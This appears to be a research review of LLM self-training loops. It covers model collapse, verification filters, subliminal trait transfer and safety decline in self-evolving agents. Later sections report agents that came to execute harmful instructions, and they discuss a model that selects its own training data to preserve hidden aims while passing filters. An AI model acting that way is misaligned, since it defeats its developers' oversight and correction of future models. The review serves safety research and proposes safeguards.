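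The main experiment had three rounds, with 300, 900 and then 2,100 programs in the pool. In each round, Schröder trained the original model afresh on the whole pool. Schröder ran the experiment four times with different random seeds. The preregistered criterion was that every round should improve on the one before in at least three of the four runs.

All four runs met it on the original exam. However, that exam consisted of programs the untrained model had failed to predict in four attempts. The model's score on those programs could hardly fall, so almost any change in its answers would look like progress. Schröder therefore tested the models again on 2,340 new programs chosen without regard to the model's failures.

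| Model | Correct on the fresh exam |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.3% |
| Round 1 (300 programs) | 8.7% |
| Round 2 (900 programs) | 13.8% |
| Round 3 (2,100 programs) | 16.7% |
| One training run, 900 programs by the untrained model | 12.4% |
| One training run, 2,100 programs by the untrained model | 14.6% |
| Untrained, majority vote over four answers | 8.1% |
| Untrained, with reasoning before answering | at least 47.3% |

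Accuracy doubled, but the results did not meet the registered criteria on this exam, because the first round brought no clear gain in any run. The second round added 5.0 points on average and the third 2.9, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

It is also unclear whether repeating the loop helped. Schröder had the untrained model write and select 2,100 programs at once, then trained on them in a single run. This reached 14.6%, 2.1 points less than three rounds of the loop, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6 points, which includes zero. The three rounds also used 57% more training steps in total. More programs clearly helped, whichever version of the model wrote them.

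The fresh exam doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed either, because no model in that comparison trained on unselected programs. The rule can't have made much difference in the first round, since the model mispredicted 84–93% of its programs at least once. By the third round this share had fallen to about half, so selection might have mattered more.

The untrained model did far better when it could work through a program before answering (last row of the table), so the training taught it to do directly a small part of what it could already do with reasoning. A majority vote would have been poor evidence here because it was no more accurate than a single answer.

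The broader system behind this experiment showed no clear gain on repository tasks, which require changes to existing software projects. After training, an eight-billion-parameter model solved an average of 23.0 out of 46 tasks, up from 20.0 (p = 0.18). It was trained on successful attempts by a 27-billion-parameter model, so this was not strictly self-training. In a separate test, the larger model trained on its own experience and did not improve, but it already solved about nine in ten of the exam's tasks. Schröder attributes the lack of progress partly to small datasets and technical failures, so the experiments don't rule out gains with a better setup.

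### Fields without an answer key

The four designs differ more in their evidence of correctness than in how they choose new material.

| Design | What it favours as new | Evidence that an answer is right | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVOL-RL | Solutions unlike others to the same problem | Agreement among the model's samples | It wins the vote |
| On-Policy Self-Training | Problems the model doesn't always solve | The model gives the same answer in a fresh context and to a paraphrase | The model repeats its mistake |
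| Knowledge detection | Questions the model answers differently without the source | A Wikipedia passage | The passage is wrong, or the model consistently misreads it |
| Lua experiment | Programs the model mispredicts at least once in four attempts | The interpreter's output | Only through a fault in running the program |

In history, medicine or law, many questions have no answer key and cannot be checked with a code interpreter. EVOL-RL cannot handle essays in its present form because it needs numerical answers to count votes. On-Policy Self-Training can write questions on any topic, but its check measures only whether the model is consistent. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors enter training and that their method can only amplify knowledge the model already has. If nearly all the wrong answers in the invented example were consistent errors, only about 40% of the new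 answers that passed the check would be right.

Where reliable documents exist, they are the most practical substitute. They can settle what a law says or what a clinical trial reported, but they can confirm only what someone has already written down. Checking a claim that is new to the world takes an experiment, an observation or expert judgment.

Experts could test a filter by judging a random sample of the new answers it accepts. If 75 out of 100 were right, the true share of right answers among all the new ones it accepts would probably be between about 66% and 83%. The sample must come from the new answers because a filter that works well on familiar answers can still fail on new ones. If nobody can judge the sample, the developer can't tell whether the filter has raised the share of right answers above 40%, and leaving the new answers out of training is the safer choice.

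## Loss of variety and accuracy over repeated rounds

A filter that improves a model in one round can still leave it worse after ten, because each round trains on text generated in the previous round. This decline is usually called *model collapse*. A model trained repeatedly on model-generated data first loses rare content, and later its text gets worse in general.

### How rare content disappears

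Suppose a model writes 1,000 documents per round and covers a certain topic once in every 1,000 documents on average. The chance that a round contains nothing about the topic is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model matches those documents exactly, the topic is lost permanently, because a model never samples anything it gives zero probability. Common topics are much less likely to disappear. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Suresh and colleagues, who found that the time a model takes to forget a word grows linearly with the word's frequency in the original corpus.

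Fitting errors also build up. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and draws the next 100 numbers from that. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is 1% too small on average. After t rounds the expected variance is

E[σₜ²] = 0.99ᵗ · σ₀²

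which is about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. Meanwhile the mean drifts, because each sample's average misses the previous mean by a random amount. The expected squared drift after 100 rounds is the other 63% of the original variance, so the mean typically ends up about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started. The distribution becomes narrow and also ends up in the wrong place.

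Most runs keep less of their variance than the 37% average, because a few runs keep much more and raise it. The median run keeps only about 13%. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 numbers per round, the expected variance falls by only 1% over 100 rounds.

Language models also lose variety through sampling settings that favour likely tokens, as Wang and colleagues suggested for their plain loop. Gambetta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B for ten rounds, each on 1,000 documents that began with 64 tokens of human text and continued with up to 64 tokens written by the model. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded unlikely tokens. After ten rounds, the entropy of the words in the model's documents had fallen by about 7.5%, and the model's accuracy at picking the sensible ending to a short passage had fallen by about 23% of its starting value. By round five, one continuation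 about a church in Bulgaria only repeated "The church is a". Training on human documents caused no such loss of entropy and a much smaller loss of accuracy.

Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*, had seen the same kind of repetition in GPT-2, a much older model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, strongly affected how soon the repetition began.

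### Replacing the old data or keeping it

Early research disagreed about how serious the problem is. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that rare events vanished when Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model entirely on the previous model's output. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) compared a loop that used only generated data, a loop that added generated data to a fixed set of real data, and a loop that brought in fresh real data every round. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) reports that only the loop with fresh data avoided degradation.

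Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't have to throw away old data. When they kept the real data and every generated batch, the models did not collapse. In the normal distribution example, if the program keeps every batch of 100 and refits to the whole pool, the expected variance in round k falls by a fraction 1/(100k²) instead of 1/100. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance is still 98.4% of the original after 100 rounds and never falls below 98%. However, the hundredth fit uses 10,000 numbers instead of 100.

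According to *Context Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Suppose a program estimates a mean from data that are 99.9% real and 0.1% from a model whose mean is off by one standard deviation. The estimate will be off by 0.001 standard deviations on average, however much data there is. With a thousand samples, random error is about 30 times larger and hides this bias. Beyond a million samples, the bias is larger than the random error, and adding more of the same mixture barely helps.

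The two results are compatible because a model can stay stable for many rounds and still gain nothing from additional data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied whether a model keeps getting worse over repeated rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues studied whether more data keeps making it better.

Later theory has largely settled whether mixing in clean data helps. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that it mitigates collapse for linear models, kernel methods, softmax classifiers and several other families, whereas replacing all the clean data with model outputs causes severe collapse. How much real data a large language model needs is less clear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says only that the share must be high enough.

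That survey also calls recovery from collapse nearly impossible, which seems too strong. Gambetta and colleagues cite a study by Bohacek and Farid in which further training on only human-made images reversed the collapse of an image generator. A developer who has kept the original data can try the same remedy. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume control of the loop, knowledge of the generator or access to labels. The developer of a self-training loop has at least the first two, though someone who collects text from the web may have none of them.

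*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a loop that uses this control. In each round, a strong labeller answers the new questions. The loop keeps all verified data from earlier rounds and trains each new model from the same base model instead of the latest one.

### OLMo-2 trained on its own text

Much of the early evidence came from small models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested larger models from the open OLMo-2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued pre-training on them. It generated text from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a sample from its original training corpus. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original corpus,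 where lower is better.

| | Before | Empty prompt, round 3 | 3 tokens, round 3 | 64 tokens, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, benchmarks | 59.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| 7B, perplexity | 11.04 | 11.84 | 11.99 | 12.01 |
| 13B, benchmarks | 65.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| 13B, perplexity | 9.61 | 10.24 | 10.07 | 10.12 |

Both measures got worse in every setting, though a loss of one or two points over three rounds is mild compared with the collapses in small models. Perplexity improved briefly in one case, after the first round of the 13B model with an empty prompt. When the researchers instead trained the same starting models on a billion tokens from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers had prepared for its next training stage, the 7B model rose to 60.6 and the 13B model stayed at 65.3. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the generated text rather than the training settings.

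They also tested perplexity as an acceptance rule for one round of the 7B model. The model generated three billion tokens from an empty prompt, and the filter kept the one-third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity.

| Text used for training | Benchmarks | Perplexity on the original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| Unfiltered | 59.5 | 11.34 |
| Lowest perplexity | 59.8 | 11.43 |
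| Middle | 59.9 | 11.37 |
| Highest perplexity | 59.5 | 11.40 |

No version beat the starting model. Choosing the most surprising text gave the same benchmark average as using no filter, and all three filters gave slightly worse perplexity. The differences are too small to rank the filters after a single round, but the results don't support selecting for surprise. A measure of variety in meaning didn't track the benchmark scores either.

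Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training depends on human-designed pipelines that bring in outside knowledge. Many of the successes fit this conclusion because they relied on human-written problems, a known way to check answers or a carefully chosen task. On logic puzzles, for example, Qi and colleagues' 12B model came close to the accuracy of the 27B model in the same family after one round of training on its own verdicts. However, the OLMo-2 experiment had no version with task prompts or a correctness check, so it doesn't show which part of such a pipeline matters.

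### When training changes the next training text

Training on generated text might harm a model because the text is poor training material, or because each update changes what the model writes next. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) separated these two causes in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*. In test-time training, a model keeps adjusting some of its parameters while in use. Their model read about 8,000 tokens of a book, then wrote 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens each, taking a training step after every chunk.

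The researchers compared this closed loop with a run in which the model also read its own chunks but discarded the updates. Keeping the updates raised surprisal on later passages from the same book by 3.01 nats per token in a model labelled 125M, 6.00 in a 760M model and 0.40 in a 3B model. The harm therefore did not grow steadily with model size.

They then had a frozen copy of the original model write every chunk while a second copy learned from the text. The learner still trained on generated text and took as many steps, but its updates could no longer affect its later training data. This removed 98.3% of the harm at 125M and 98.8% at 760M, the two sizes they tested. The learner's parameters even moved further from their starting values than in the closed loop. In these experiments, nearly all the harm came from feedback rather than from the text being generated.

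The normal distribution behaves similarly. If all the samples come from the original distribution, every fit has an expected variance of 99% of the original, whether it is the first or the hundredth. The drawback of a frozen generator is that the training text does not improve as the models do. That loss may be small in some cases. In Schröder's Lua experiment, programs from the untrained model worked nearly as well as those from three rounds of the loop.

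Real text can also interrupt the feedback. When Luo and colleagues replaced 33 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced chunks of real text, only about 6% of the harm remained. When they grouped the same 33 chunks into bursts, about 60% remained. With only 11 evenly spaced chunks, 37% remained. Adding human text every round may therefore do less harm than adding the same total amount in occasional large batches.

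They also tried a rule called Settlement, which keeps an update only if it doesn't raise the model's surprisal on a separate passage of real text. Settlement nearly eliminated the harm, but mostly by rejecting updates. It accepted 22 of 936 at 125M and 18 of 312 at 760M. On a stream of real text, it accepted 89 of 113, so it doesn't reject most updates in every setting.

Checking how well an update fits its own text would not have revealed the damage. In a separate test, the average update improved predictions of the chunk it came from but worsened predictions of the next real passage. The damage was very uneven. Late in the closed loop, updating on a recorded passage worsened predictions by an average of 0.75 nats but a median of only 0.006. All the updates that worsened predictions by more than 0.5 nats came from four of the 24 recorded streams.

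This loop trained the model after every chunk, much more often than most self-training loops do, and used no filter in the main comparison. The results also depended on the training settings. Qwen3-4B, trained with an ordinary optimiser, lost 1.23 nats at one learning rate but showed no clear harm at a rate ten times lower.

### A decline with a correct reward

An outside check doesn't guarantee stability. Song and colleagues' code models declined despite a compile check. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used a stronger check, a grader that runs each program and rewards only those that solve the problem. In one reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

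That curve comes from a single run. In the main experiment, Lin trained the 7B model in ten consecutive stretches of 20 steps and repeated this with five random seeds. On average, pass@1 peaked at 34.3% within a stretch and ended the stretch at 16.6%. Part of this gap would appear even if the model never changed, because the highest of 20 noisy scores is nearly always above the last one. The scores seem very noisy. In a shorter experiment, they started at 25% and reached 100% at some step within the first 50, which is implausible for a 7B model on competitive programming unless each score covers only a few problems.

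Other measurements differ on how much ability the model lost. After five stretches of training, the 7B model scored 12.3% on one test, down from 25.0% before training. Models trained the same way scored 41.5% on a second test. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, since an untrained 32B model scored 37.7% on the first test and 34.2% on the second. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of training is unstable, but weaker evidence that the model steadily loses its ability to program.

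Lin attributes the decline to the model settling on a narrow set of solutions, but this remains a conjecture because Lin tracked only pass@1 during training. The explanation would fit the fall in pass@8 that Wang and colleagues measured in their plain loop. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself did not prevent the decline. Scoring each program relative to others for the same problem raised the final score from 11.8% to more than 20%, as did stopping each stretch of training soon after the point where the previous one had peaked. When Lin combined these two changes, two of three runs improved further, but the third fell to zero in its last stretch.

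### What a filter can and cannot prevent

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that selecting generated data can prevent collapse if the selection relies on verification. The check does not have to be perfect. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) states that Feng and colleagues' condition for preventing collapse depends on how often the check accepts right labels and how often it accepts wrong ones. These two rates also determined the odds in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs.

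Sheen and Zhou study a model that predicts numbers by linear regression. The model adds random noise to its predictions, an outside check accepts those within a tolerance of the true value, and the model trains on the accepted ones. Suppose the true value is 12, the model predicts 10 and the tolerance is 1. The result then depends on the noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Share accepted | Average accepted value |
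|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 21% | 11.9 |
| 30 | 2.7% | 12.0 |

With little noise, hardly any samples pass, and the accepted values are at the near edge of the permitted range. More noise produces accepted values on both sides of the truth, so their average moves towards it. Too much noise wastes most of the samples. A stricter tolerance brings the accepted values closer to the truth but leaves fewer of them.

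When all the model's parameters can change and enough varied samples pass the check, the part of the squared error that comes from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/σ)⁴, where δ is the tolerance and σ, which is larger, is the standard deviation of the noise. Halving the tolerance would cut that part to about a sixteenth. With a strict enough check, it shrinks by a constant factor every round, so repeated self-training can improve a model instead of making it collapse. The improvement comes from the check, which uses the true value even though it reveals only whether a prediction is close enough.

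The theory also predicts that a perfect check helps much less when the noise is small compared with the model's errors. Mostly the inputs that the model already predicts well will pass, so the training set contains accurate answers to a narrow range of questions. STaR without hints has the same limitation, since it learns nothing from questions the model never gets right.

Selecting only correct answers does not preserve the variety among them either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated selection as optimisation. If people or a program keep choosing by the same preference, training gradually maximises that preference, including any bias in it.

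Even a slight preference compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose half of a model's correct solutions are short and half are long, and the check accepts 90% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones. If each new model matches the accepted set exactly, the odds of short to long grow by a factor of 1.125 per round, and after 20 rounds 91% of the solutions are short. If a fifth of each training set is original data with equal numbers of both, the share of short solutions levels off at about 61%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) also describes real data as stabilising. It studies preferences that change along with the model, and warns that they can drift and that diversity can collapse, a risk that also applies to a self-gate.

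A filter cannot bring back an output that the model has stopped producing, but changing the outputs can. Gillman and colleagues trained a model of human movement for 50 rounds and used a physics simulator to correct the generated movements before each round. The model avoided collapse even when trained on as much generated data as real data. Without correction, its movements eventually stopped following the instructions or the laws of physics. Their proof that correction makes the training loop more stable assumes an ideal corrector, which in effect replaces part of the generated data with samples from the best possible model. Language has no such general simulator, although an interpreter can supply the right output for a program.

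### Whether favouring novelty restores rare content

Collapse makes text more predictable, so selecting unpredictable text might prevent it. Gambetta and colleagues tested this with a pool of 15,000 human documents and all the documents their model had written so far. In each round, they trained on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity under the current model. This largely prevented collapse, and on some measures it worked slightly better than training on randomly chosen human documents.

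However, humans had written 97% to 100% of the documents selected in each round. The rule worked mainly by finding human text without needing labels, which is useful when a developer can't tell where documents came from. This is little evidence of how the rule would perform in a loop where every candidate comes from the model. The few generated documents that the rule selected came mostly from earlier rounds, before the model's outputs had lost much variety.

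A second experiment, by Gambetta and colleagues, comes closer to that situation. They divided 10,000 generated documents into ten groups by perplexity and trained a separate copy of the original model on each group for one round. Copies trained on more surprising text collapsed less, meaning they spread their probability more evenly over possible next tokens. But a model can become more uncertain without recovering rare facts or styles, and Nakamura and colleagues found no benefit on benchmarks from choosing the most surprising third of OLMo-2's text.

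Suppose the program in the normal distribution example keeps only the half of its samples furthest from the mean and refits to those. The variance then grows by about 86% per round and is nearly 500 times the original after ten rounds. A milder preference for distant samples could cancel the usual 1% loss of variance, but setting it correctly requires knowing the original variance, and it would not return the mean to its original value.

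In a language model, surprisal also can't separate rare but valid content from mistakes. If a reliable check removes the mistakes, sampling more widely can help, as the noise did in Sheen and Zhou's regression. If the model no longer produces some content at all, the developer has to add text from elsewhere. The simplest source is the original data, if the developer has kept it.

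## Unwanted behaviour that passes through the filter

A loop can raise a model's benchmark scores while preserving or worsening behaviour that the acceptance rule doesn't measure. If a tenth of a model's solutions flatter the user and those solutions are correct as often as the rest, a rule that checks only the answers keeps the share at a tenth. If flattering solutions pass slightly more often, their share grows every round, as the share of short solutions did in the earlier example.

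Training can also change behaviour that doesn't appear in the training text, because the model uses the same parameters for everything. After many rounds of training on problems that it always attempts, a model may become less likely to refuse a harmful request.

### Whether feedback from a model amplifies its flaws

Developers often use a model to supply the training signal, for instance by having it rewrite answers or choose the better of two. One objection is that any flaw in that model then affects the signal. A model that rates flattery highly will choose flattering answers, and the next model, trained on those answers, may rate flattery even higher. Early experiments with this kind of feedback found more benefit than harm, but a model could improve on average while one bad habit gets worse.

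In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such habits grow. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, by fine-tuning them on a small set of examples. Each later model started from the original parameters and trained on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait out of 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in round four or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

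This happened in only 12 of 270 runs in which the models wrote free-form documents. Amplification was also rare and fragile when the models answered users' questions. With 24 initial examples, one model became more superstitious over time, but with 26 it almost entirely lost the trait. None of ten repeats of the first run with new random seeds reproduced the rise, although five of ten did in a similar test of sycophancy. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one ended up writing mostly emojis. With enough data, a trait could persist for at least 20 rounds without growing.

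These loops had no acceptance rule, so they show how imitation affects a trait but not how selection does. Another experiment came closer to selection by using Direct Preference Optimization to raise the probability of the latest model's answers relative to the original model's. When each round continued from the latest parameters, traits grew under a wide range of settings, often while the answers stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round almost always prevented this growth.

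The growth is expected, because this setup rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original. Roe and colleagues use it to represent users who consistently prefer the newest version. The result is good evidence that a steady preference can amplify a trait, but it doesn't show how often real judges have such a preference. STaR already restarts from the original model every round, whereas reinforcement learning normally keeps updating the same parameters.

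### Traits that leave no visible trace

Restarting doesn't remove a trait if the training text still carries it, and the text can do so without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat it:

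1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes any output that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
3. The student, a copy of the same starting model without the system prompt, trains on 10,000 of these sequences.
4. A control student trains on sequences from the model without the system prompt, and the researchers ask both students for their favourite animal.

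Cloud and colleagues found that students often acquired the teacher's preference. The researchers also transmitted misaligned behaviour, and they trained students on code and written reasoning as well as numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

Van der Weijden and colleagues extended the test to politicians. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after control training, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to favour him. But Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

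Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same parameters. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as saying that a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's loss.

A simplified version shows why. Let δ be the small parameter change that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jδ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

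δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. If δ came from a small training step that made praise of owls more likely, imitating the teacher on number sequences either makes that praise more likely too or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, so the overlap can be negative.

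The theorem covers one small training step, while real students take many steps on sampled and filtered text. It makes the effect plausible but doesn't guarantee it, as the results for elephants show. The teacher and student also don't always need to share a starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says only that transfer is most consistent between models with the same origin, and Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language.

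A self-training loop automatically meets the shared-start condition, because the writer and the learner come from the same model. If they are identical, the difference between them, δ, is zero and nothing transfers. They differ if the developer restarts training from the original model, or if the model writes under instructions that the developer removes before training, as with STaR's hints.

A content filter is unlikely to catch such data, because no individual sequence expresses the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish sequences from a writer with the trait from control sequences. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. A novelty score would probably miss these sequences too, because they look ordinary and so should have ordinary surprisal. If the previous round's writer had the same trait, ATRI's proxy model would already have trained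 on any slight pattern the trait left, so the trait would add nothing to the gain. These predictions about novelty scores follow from how the scores work, but these experiments did not test them.

It is less certain how far the effect applies to other kinds of training. Many of the experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and changes a model only through small added matrices. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect disappeared when training could change all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect to be reliable only with this kind of restricted training, but treats the restriction as part of the mechanism. It proposes that the teacher's system prompt acts like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Loops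 that train all of a model's parameters may therefore be less vulnerable.

Vo and colleagues tested how a model's preference for owls carries over through ten generations of training. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls and had it write number sequences. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on the digits and punctuation the previous model had written. The fine-tuned copy mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. That share fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

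When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But on every question, their internal activations still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with the trait. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's average difference to the original model's activations, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait if it is run under the wrong conditions.

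The researchers chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their outputs passed the filter, so these lineages were not typical. In another lineage, where very few outputs passed, the trait did not persist.

### Traits that travel through scores

A judge can pass a trait to a student model without writing any text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B students write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student, made to favour one animal by a system prompt or fine-tuning. The student's reward was the log-probability the judge gave its list. A second student trained under a judge that favoured a different animal, so the researchers could separate the effect of the preference from the reward's other effects.

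Models shifted towards the judge's animal by a statistically significant amount in 17 of 46 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animal pair. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and sampled answers changed in only two combinations. The shift disappeared in the two combinations where Kim and Choi removed the difference between the judges' scores. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers also changed how the Qwen model described itself, but moved its implied choices by at most one percentage point.

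No combination reached the researchers' threshold when the judge came from the other model family. None did with an eight-billion-parameter judge either, even one from the student's own family, so sharing a family was not enough. Effects this small are easy to miss, but across all the combinations a same-model judge had a clearly larger effect than a judge from the other family.

### Safety after self-training

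In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured models' safety before and after self-training. The models included several trained with Absolute Zero, the self-play method for coding. Safety scores fell in every model trained on its own data, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Tests every ten steps over 200 steps showed a gradual decline. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer from tasks it generates, refused harmful instructions before self-training but carried them out afterwards. It also stopped avoiding phishing links.

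Shao and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point, so the results don't show whether self-written tasks caused the decline or whether the same amount of training on human-written tasks would have had a similar effect. Some of the Absolute Zero models started from base models, which had not had the usual training as assistants.

Agents can become less safe even when their parameters stay fixed. Shao and colleagues gave a 480-billion-parameter coding model strategies distilled from its own earlier work, and its refusal rate for risky programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) that attacks on agents succeeded much more often soon after the agents began storing experience, and that the agents did not recover. Experience from harmless tasks was enough to reduce safety. They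 attribute this to such experience favouring acting over refusing, an explanation that could also apply to a model trained only on completed tasks.

In *SEABench* (2026), self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for agents that had not evolved. But the evolved agents completed more ordinary tasks in all but one of the combinations tested, so a developer who looked only at task scores would have accepted nearly all of these changes.

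The damage is difficult to repair. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that existing defences assume a single round of fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so later rounds of a loop can undo them.

### A model that chooses its own training data

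*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that a fully autonomous loop needs the model to select training data using its own internal states. A model with aims of its own could then favour data that preserves them. When judging answers, it could reject correct ones that would weaken those aims and keep equally correct ones that would not, and its benchmark scores could still rise.

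To pass unwanted behaviour through the filter deliberately, the model would need aims that extend beyond the current task and some knowledge that its choices affect later versions. It would also have to predict which data would change those aims, and get its selections past any other checks. Good performance on mathematics or code does not imply any of these conditions.

The evidence is indirect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model designs its successor and must choose between its developers' goals and loyalty to its own values. The model's answer to this hypothetical question may have little to do with how it would filter thousands of solutions. Kim and Choi's results support one step of the argument, since a judge's preference reached the student through scores alone. However, the researchers had given the judge that preference, and nothing suggests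 that the judge was trying to pass it on.

Selection can also preserve a disposition when the model has no aim of preserving it. A perplexity rule keeps the outputs that are most typical of the model, along with whatever habits they contain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that gives a student model a trait by selecting existing examples according to how well they agree with a biased teacher. I think the worry about this ordinary bias has better support than the worry about deliberate selection, and it gives developers a reason to limit a model's control over its training data even if they doubt that models have lasting aims.

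*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that the selection signal must not rest solely on the preferences of the model or of a second model that checks it, because the two can come to reward each other's mistakes. A compiler or a known answer provides a test of correctness that meets this requirement, but neither measures flattery or willingness to refuse.

### Safeguards for behaviour

Developers can test behaviour as well as performance between rounds. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) counts safety as degraded if the average probability of refusing harmful prompts falls more than a set margin below the original model's. Comparing with the original is important because a model whose refusal rate falls by one percentage point per round would always pass a two-point test against the previous round, yet would lose 20 points in 20 rounds.

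The tests should include runs with several system prompts and with none, since Vo and colleagues' models showed their trait under one prompt but not under another. They should also check for traits other than the one a developer suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can make a different, related trait more likely in the student, which a test for the original trait could miss.

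Two papers look for hidden traits in the parameter changes instead. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares the changes from training on different datasets. The part due to the trait is small but nearly identical each time, while the other parts vary, so researchers can look for a trait without knowing what it is. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares a LoRA update with directions that represent words in the original model, and doesn't need the training data. These methods are new, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how countermeasures affect useful learning.

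Records of where data came from can help when the text itself shows no sign of a problem. For each accepted text, a developer can store which version of the model wrote it, what instructions that version had and which judge approved it. If a later test finds a problem, the developer can remove everything the affected versions wrote, then retrain from an earlier model. Retraining without removing the text may not be enough, because the trait Vo and colleagues studied survived ten restarts by passing through the training text.

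Based on Kim and Choi's results, a judge with a different origin should reduce the transfer of hidden preferences, but it can still reward visible flattery. Kim and Choi also suggest testing a judge before training by giving it opposite dispositions in turn, such as a liking for rude answers and then for polite ones, and checking whether the difference in scores would push the student towards either one. In their experiments, the test helped identify where transfer would not occur, but it didn't reliably predict the final result because the effect sometimes reversed during training.

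People can also read a random sample of the accepted texts, which may reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. If 300 texts contain no example of a behaviour, its true rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 examples in a training set of a million texts. Even reading every text is unlikely to reveal a preference for owls in a list of numbers.
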